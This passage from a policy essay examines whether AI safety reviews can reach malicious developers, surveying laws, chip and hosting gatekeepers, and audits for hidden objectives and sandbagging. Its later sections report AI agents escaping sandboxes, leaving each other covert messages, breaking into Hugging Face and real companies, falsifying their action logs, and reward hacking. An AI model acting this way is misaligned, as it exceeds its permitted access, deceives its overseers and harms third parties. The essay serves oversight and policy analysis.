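Others question what winning would mean. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Rendall and colleagues warn that either country could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that both could lose control of what they build. They also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

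China's public response was hostile. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the first essay a "Cold War playbook" that used safety as a pretext. The newspaper said Amodei wanted "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as translated in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei did propose to hold China back, so the complaint has some basis. That doesn't show his safety worries are false, since a person can believe both that AI is dangerous and that China should not lead in it.

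The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* also argues that asking America to slow down conflicts with asking it to widen its lead. It applies a two-competitor model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, both competitors want to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. The article argues that Amodei's plan assumes the second of these outcomes. In the model, the follower stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when its supply of chips falls.

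That is an argument for sharing evidence of danger with China. Chip controls may still be useful, because a follower that wants to speed up may lack the means. But a country that sees the controls as an attack may be less willing to believe the other side's warnings.

### A reckless rival and a malicious one

Chinese developers aren't all malicious just because Trump and Amodei both treat China as a rival. A company in the US or China may cut tests because it expects the other side to do the same. Such a company would prefer a race in which everyone is careful, so an agreement could change its behaviour if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

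It would be hard to check whether each side was keeping an agreement. Amodei compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the American and Soviet treaties that limited nuclear missiles, and thinks it may be just about possible. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The easier agreements may therefore be those that both sides would want to keep anyway. Amodei suggests starting with a ban on AI help for biological weapons, along with tests of powerful models before release. The two governments have already arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he welcomed in his second essay.

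A malicious state might keep some agreements too, because it has its own reasons to avoid losing control of a model or helping terrorists make a disease that could spread to its own people. But it would have no such reason to give up a model it wanted for attacks on other countries. Criminals would not join an agreement, and evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe would not deter a group that wants mass destruction.

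A careful developer can't persuade a malicious one to test by setting a good example, or punish it by testing less. The careful developer's only reason to test less would be to try to stay ahead. That won't work against people who wait for careful companies to publish a model and then alter it, because they would also get the model sooner, along with any faults the tests would have found.

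## Can a review reach a developer that does not want one?

A malicious developer won't copy a careful one's habits, so someone else would have to make it accept a review. The argument's remaining premise is that nobody can, because reviews bind only those who accept them. Whether this is true depends on who demands the review. The demand could come from the developer's own managers, a contractor they hire, a government with legal powers, or a *gatekeeper*, a business that can ask for a check before providing a service the developer needs. Chip sellers, cloud providers and sites that host models are gatekeepers.

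### Reviews that a developer can refuse

A malicious developer could avoid the kinds of safety review that developers run or pay for themselves. It would not need to hold one, and if it hired an outside tester, it could end the contract as soon as the tester asked an awkward question.

Much of the US government's testing is also voluntary. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that CAISI tests models under "voluntary agreements" with their developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway mainly worries that CAISI depends too much on the companies it tests, but a malicious developer would not sign an agreement in the first place.

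On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. AP reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord has no legal force and covers only companies that chose to sign.

However, a law can make a company keep promises that it wrote itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and fines them if they don't follow it. The company decides most of what the framework contains, but its managers can't quietly drop it when a competitor gets ahead. Such a law is more useful against a company that becomes reckless than against one that was malicious from the start.

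### What the law can demand

Four laws apply, or soon will, to developers of the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028.

| Law | Whom its main duties cover | What it requires | Maximum fine |
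|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
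| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, as in California | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU has the strongest powers over a company that refuses a review. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and tell the provider to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for a single violation in California. But these powers work best on companies that want European customers. A developer with no business in Europe could ignore the fine, and people there could still download its model.

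Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the European, Californian and New York rules generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they address them. Illinois also requires outside verification, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first American state to require independent audits. California dropped audits from SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, so at least one company that the law would bind was willing to accept it.

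The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. However, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own safety framework, but does not decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

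In the same version, a large developer must file a statement with the state every year from 2027, listing its owners, offices and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue at which the law would cover a company. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the audits start in 2028.

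American companies can't easily avoid these laws by moving to another state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to serve as a national standard, since frontier developers offer their models in all three states. Federal law could still override them. Hatheway notes that the White House issued an executive order against state AI rules in December 2025.

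### Whom the laws leave out

A small malicious developer would fall below nearly all the thresholds. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which by the earlier estimate cost roughly $60 million in chip time. At the same efficiency, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million.

The computing power used to train a model doesn't count toward the total of someone who later alters it. California counts the computing power that a developer has itself used or intends to use, so a person who strips a frontier model's safeguards in ten minutes doesn't become a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

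California's law also has a gap for companies with many chips and little revenue. A developer that uses investors' money to train a frontier model must publish some basic information about it and report critical incidents, but the fines for not doing so apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

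These laws largely leave out governments too. The Illinois bill defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental group, and the EU AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. The laws therefore do little to deter a government that trains a model to attack other countries, which is potentially the most dangerous kind of malicious developer.

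Legislators could lower the thresholds, but that would cover thousands of hobbyists and small firms, and a civil fine won't deter a criminal who is planning a theft. If failing to register or submit to review were a crime, though, the police could arrest someone for hiding a dangerous model before he used it, without having to prove what he meant to do with it. The three American laws don't allow this because they impose only civil penalties.

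### Rules for downstream developers alone

Legislators can also regulate how people adapt and use models. According to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, American states have mostly done this, with rules for AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and insurance. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the study mentioned earlier (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), weak rules of this kind are the ones that can backfire.

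In the simplest version of their model, a general-purpose developer adds some safety to a product, and then a downstream company adds more. Each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay an amount equal to the product's total safety, and here the two companies split the revenue equally.

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.5. Each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

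Now suppose the law requires the downstream company, but not the general-purpose developer, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The general-purpose developer can choose to add no safety, because it knows the downstream company will do all the work rather than lose the product. The general-purpose developer's profit rises to 0.2, while the downstream company's falls to 0.04. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the downstream company is doing more than before. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety.

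Rules for both companies work much better. If the general-purpose developer must add at least 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Laufer similarly argued in Fast Company Middle East that it is a mistake to look for the single company best placed to prevent harm, because a rule for one company changes what the others do.

Everyone in the model obeys the law. Suppose instead that a general-purpose developer relies on the downstream rule and adds no safety, and one of its downstream developers is malicious and ignores the rule. The product then has no safety, when it would have had 0.25 without the rule. This matters only for protections that a malicious developer can't easily remove, such as leaving dangerous research out of the training data. Even so, it is a reason to regulate not only the people who alter an AI model but also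 the company that trains it, since a reviewer can find that company.

### Chips and cloud services

Gatekeepers can check people who would ignore a law. Only a few companies sell or rent out enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions depend on how powerful the chips are, who wants them and where they are going, not on whether the buyer tests its models. But a seller that must already check its customers could also ask for evidence of a safety review. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who train very large models, keep records of their work and cut off any who break the rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign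 customers and to tell the government when those customers train certain large models.

Buyers get around chip controls. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Meta used about 16,000 chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. The smuggled chips did not all go to one buyer, but a state or a large company could evidently get enough to train a powerful model.

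Controls can still slow a developer down without stopping it. Tighter rules on renting chips allegedly led Z.ai to postpone releases in 2026, as described earlier. A small criminal group would find it much harder than a large company to replace a supplier that turned it away. But these controls don't affect someone who alters a downloaded model on a $400 laptop, which is roughly how most malicious developers probably work.

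### Sites that host models

People who alter models usually get them from a hosting site, and many upload the altered versions to one. Hugging Face, the largest, has banned some of these uploads for some time. Its policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), prohibits content that tries to "transmit or generate malicious code".

Hugging Face enforces the rule unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. It isn't clear that all of these break the policy, since a model that will write malware on request may have been altered for legitimate research. But Hugging Face could easily find them, because the uploaders label them.

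Journalists have found the same inconsistency with other kinds of content. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face took down models that imitated the Chinese president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that when Transformer sent the company links to models used to make sexual deepfakes, the company removed only some of them.

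Hugging Face also bans sexual images of people who have not consented to them. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit from July 2026, found evidence that only 3 per cent of the image-editing apps it examined on the site moderated their output. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that seven of the nine most popular models complied when auditors asked them to undress a fictional woman.

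The site does more to protect the people who download from it. According to *Hugging Face*, by the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, a partner company scans models for code that could damage a user's device, and users can see the results before downloading. A hosting site has a commercial reason to protect its users, but much less reason to protect people those users might harm.

Other businesses can pressure a hosting site. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people because payment companies demanded it, though no law had forced it to. The ban applied only to Civitai, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

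A user may not need a hosting site. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a start-up that sells online access to altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3. The company markets the service to security professionals who want to imitate attackers, but it doesn't yet have robust checks on who its customers are.

Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, bought the model-hosting site Hugging Face in 2026. It could now apply the same standards to developers who buy its chips and those who upload models to the site. But it profits when more people run more models, and strict checks could reduce that use.

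### Two older systems of checks

App stores show how much a gatekeeper can block when it checks everything before publication. Apple said it reviewed about 7.7 million app submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.9 million, or one in four. Most of the rejected developers were probably careless rather than malicious, but Apple said it rejected more than 43,000 submissions for containing hidden or undocumented features. Google said it blocked 2.36 million apps that broke its Play store rules in the same year and banned more than 158,000 developer accounts.

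Comparing apps that went through a check with apps that didn't is a better measure than these figures, which don't show how many harmful apps got through. Google reported in 2025 that it had found over 50 times more malware among Android apps from the open internet than among apps on its store. The difference is partly because malware makers avoid the store, so the checks may have moved malware elsewhere as well as preventing it. Even then, users who stay with the store are safer. Both companies earn money from controlling how people get apps, so they have an interest in making their reviews look effective.

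Screening by companies that make synthetic DNA is closer to the worst risks from AI. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to do both, and the consortium estimates that they have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. Screening has been largely voluntary in the United States. A 2024 federal framework applied to buyers with federal research funding, and the White House ordered a revision of it in 2025.

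In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them. Some suppliers may have correctly judged that the customer was legitimate, and fragments are not a working virus. But the result suggests that a screening system can cover most of an industry and still miss the orders it is meant to catch.

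App stores can do a lot of good with imperfect checks, because each harmful app they block spares some users. A person who wants a biological weapon needs only one supplier to make a mistake. Suppose each supplier independently refuses 95 per cent of dangerous orders. Someone who tries ten suppliers would still have a 40 per cent chance of success. But a supplier that refuses an order can also report it, so each attempt gives the police a chance to find the buyer. That risk is presumably why Aum Shinrikyo avoided legitimate suppliers.

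For common crimes such as fraud, checks on AI models would need to resemble app-store review, since reducing the number of crimes is worthwhile even if some still happen. For rare catastrophes, the checks would need to cover almost every point of access. That is harder for open-weight models than for DNA, because a customer who wants more DNA must place another order, while anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it indefinitely.

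### What a missing review can reveal

Even when review is voluntary, outsiders can learn something about the developers that avoid it. Suppose they know that nine of ten developers are careful and one is malicious, but not which one. Each developer then has a 1 in 10 chance of being malicious. If eight of the careful developers publish reviews and the malicious one doesn't, the chance rises to 1 in 2 for each of the two left unreviewed.

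In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a stronger version of this idea, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Buyers who know this will be suspicious of any seller who stays silent.

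For example, suppose five developers have models that would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in a safety review. If none of them publishes, outsiders can only assume that each model would score the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 would look better if they published, so they do. The other three average 40, so the developer with 60 now gains by publishing. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and outsiders can infer that its model would score worst.

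Outsiders can draw conclusions from a developer's silence only if they know the developer exists. A company with thousands of chips is hard to hide, but someone who alters models at home can go unnoticed.

Reviews also cost money, which gives honest developers a reason not to publish one. Suppose 1,000 people alter open-weight models, one of them is malicious, and only 100 of the honest ones can afford a review. If those 100 publish reviews, the chance that a developer without one is malicious rises only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900. Cheap, standard reviews would therefore make a missing review stronger evidence of malice, particularly among small developers.

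People may also not be suspicious enough when someone withholds information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess it. Players who withheld their number tended to have a low one, but their partners guessed too high.

Finally, the inference changes nothing unless someone acts on it. A company that loses customers by refusing a review may change its mind, but a criminal group won't lose customers who want a model without safeguards. A gatekeeper could make it harder to stay silent by asking unreviewed developers for more information before selling them computing power. It should ask before refusing to sell, because in the example with ten developers, half of the suspicion falls on a careful developer.

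### A malicious developer that submits

A malicious developer may prefer to undergo a review and hide what it is doing. If the malicious developer in the example had an even chance of publishing a clean review, the chance that an unreviewed developer is malicious would be 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 2. A clean review would also make the malicious developer look trustworthy. The protection a review gives then depends on whether auditors can find something a developer has deliberately put in a model.

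Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group of researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would reward, even when users would not want it. Among other quirks, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit this objective when asked.

Four other teams then had three days to investigate. They knew the model had been trained to behave in some worrying way, but not what the behaviour was. Three teams found the hidden objective. These teams had the model's weights and training data, so they could search the data and look for revealing patterns inside the model as well as question it. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer would.

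The experiment had only four teams, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from access rather than skill or luck. The auditors also worked for the company that had planted the objective and had good reason to trust the training data they received.

Later work has made such audits faster but not reliable. In July 2025 Anthropic described AI agents that investigate other models. Working alone, an agent found the same planted objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models on which researchers can compare auditing methods. The models have 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The audits' success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models.

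Hidden abilities may be harder to find than hidden objectives. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), UK AISI had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately performed worse than they could. A second team could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming on purpose. Briefly retraining the models on a correct answer brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved the scores of some models that had not been hiding any. An auditor who relied on this method might therefore accuse an innocent developer.

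A real malicious developer would also control the records it gave its auditors. The auditors would have to confirm that the training data they received was complete and that the model they examined was the one in use. Testing the model alone can't establish either. Outside testers often have a few days and no access to the weights, much like the team that failed.

Employees may know about problems that an auditor can't find. California's law protects staff responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Training a frontier model takes many people, so a company with a harmful purpose would have to keep all of them quiet or hide the purpose from most of them. Whistleblower protections don't help with a criminal who works alone, because he has no colleagues to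 report him, and he is unlikely to volunteer for an audit either.

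## What do reviews achieve if only well-meaning developers undergo them?

Even if the fourth premise is true and no malicious developer ever undergoes a review, reviews could still reduce harm that doesn't involve a malicious developer. A careful company can lose control of its own model, or its customers can use the model to hurt people. METR, which wants companies to test earlier, accepts that tests just before release can prevent a lot of misuse, such as customers using a model for cybercrime.

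The criminal and terrorist cases above provide plenty of evidence of misuse. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also provided detailed evidence of accidents when both described how their models had broken into real organisations during tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several models could hack. It ran the models as agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. It also switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some of the tasks may have had no known solution.

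Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another on a server meant only for downloading software, and they found a way from there onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly with login details that other people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

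Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents already had the right answers but expected the scorer to reject them because the agents had cheated to get them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

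Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some refused to join in, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing took part quickly.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a day after a security alert about unusual activity on its network. It made its involvement public on 21 July.

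### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. In each, Claude's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

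Anthropic missed a fourth incident in its first search. It found that one in August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR.

| Model | What it did | What happened when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database of real records | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
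| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | It reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | It eventually concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was too generous to its models. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the attack with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in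 ways that justified continuing, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

OpenAI may have had many more incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the incidents may vary a lot in seriousness.

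The documented breaches were all far less harmful than the disasters that safety reviews are supposed to prevent. They show that well-meaning companies can lose control of agents that know how to hack, but not how likely a much worse accident is.

### Could an earlier review have caught them?

Reviewing finished products could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point and argues that outside testers need to be involved much earlier.

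A reviewer of OpenAI's research in May or June could have found plenty. OpenAI traces the problem to 8 May, when an agent in training tried to get onto the internet to complete a spreadsheet. Within a week, agents in another training run were leaving notes for one another. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around that time one of OpenAI's teams noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

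On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The leaders handling the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed warnings and failed to act on them.

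A developer that skipped safety tests such as ExploitGym would have avoided this particular attack, but its agents might still have broken out, because the first signs of this behaviour appeared in ordinary training. In late May, for example, agents in training used other people's exposed login details to create a page on Hugging Face.

OpenAI already had software that might have caught the agents. The software monitors many of its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but OpenAI had not applied it to those tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight.

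Anthropic had a similar gap. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it monitored its own staff's use of coding agents but usually checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. Its monitoring was weakest for tests that outside companies ran. Anthropic says it would have found the problem sooner if someone had checked the internet connections before each test and watched the logs during it.

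In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out that the earliest breach then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have found it. The fourth incident strengthens this criticism, since it happened in January and took about seven months to find. Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models' behaviour also gave no warning that the problem was so severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real.

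### When reviews change decisions

Finding a problem does little good if the company carries on anyway, as OpenAI did on 27 June. But in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This internal review made a difference even at a well-meaning company, by keeping a model that might exceed its instructions away from the public. However, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents and might have released the model in a calmer year. It also had a commercial reason to hold back, since few businesses want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The model also still exists, so someone could steal it.

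Reviews can also change how a company trains a model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of *reward hacking* in the training of Mythos Preview, meaning that the model earned rewards by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task properly. For example, it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training and restarted from a version that had not learned these habits.

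In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. Anthropic says it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, including some that were broken or easy to cheat on, and removed the faulty tasks until they were fixed.

To see what such checks might prevent, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that invited cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a scorer. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models behaved as badly.

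This is unusually direct evidence that reviewing training can prevent harm, because the researchers compared the same model with and without the faulty tasks. But they trained it on a concentrated set of bad tasks, so the result probably exaggerates what would happen if a company just checked its training less. Anthropic also ran the experiment on its own product, and the attacks happened only in simulations.

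The checks were imperfect. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training too long.

### What reviews miss

Outside testers are short of money as well as time, because good tests are becoming expensive. Axios reported that one evaluation company wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, it would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it. Many models also score so highly on older tests that the results no longer distinguish between them.

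Testers depend on companies' goodwill too. Lawrence Chan, who used to work for METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." A tester who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one, even if the company never makes a threat.

Models might also behave better when they recognise a safety test, which would make them seem safer than they are. The opposite problem occurred in Anthropic's incidents, where models attacked real companies while writing that the targets were simulated, so behaviour that would have been harmless in a proper test did real damage.

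Even improved test results can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after they had correctly stated that the situation was simulated. They might have stopped if the target had been real, but in April Mythos 5 had also stated that its situation was simulated while it was attacking real systems.

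A reviewer may not be able to trust the transcripts either. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, though all the alterations they saw were small. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but a human reviewer who read only the recorded actions could also have been misled.

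### Evaluators inside the company

One response to these problems is to use *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. They can examine a model during training, see which activities the company monitors, and ask staff why they ignored a warning. They may also have months instead of days to do their work.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a small-scale example. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, which shared over a thousand complete transcripts and did not pay for the work. But the investigation mostly covered a single week in July, so it left out the earlier training runs where the first warning signs had appeared. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions noted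 in the text.

METR's investigation of Anthropic's breaches has broader terms. It will last at least eight weeks, and METR can speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

Both companies have since begun longer arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators.

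Accenture's role as an evaluator shows how hard it is to find evaluators who are both capable and independent. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

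On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below also come from ITPro, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine attempts to control them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
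| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but critics say the evaluators' access falls short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone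 else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment.

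What happened in May shows why the restrictions on conversation matter. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet, but the people who later handled the response didn't know how important this was. An evaluator who could read internal chat might have noticed, while one who could talk only to approved employees might have remained as uninformed as OpenAI's leaders.

In June, staff knew about the activity and let the test continue, so an evaluator with access would still have had to persuade them to stop it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight in their decisions. Apollo did negotiate the right to tell the public about the limits on its work at OpenAI, so readers of its reports should at least be able to tell what it could not check.

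### How much a review is worth

Whether reviews do more good than harm depends on where the harm comes from. The following figures are invented.

Suppose that without reviews, AI would cause 100 units of expected harm: 20 from malicious developers, 50 from misuse of other developers' models, and 30 from accidents. Reviews cut the harm from misuse and accidents by a quarter, or 20 units. They also delay careful developers, who then have less time to prepare defences. If this raises the harm from malicious developers by a tenth, or 2 units, reviews prevent 18 units of harm overall.

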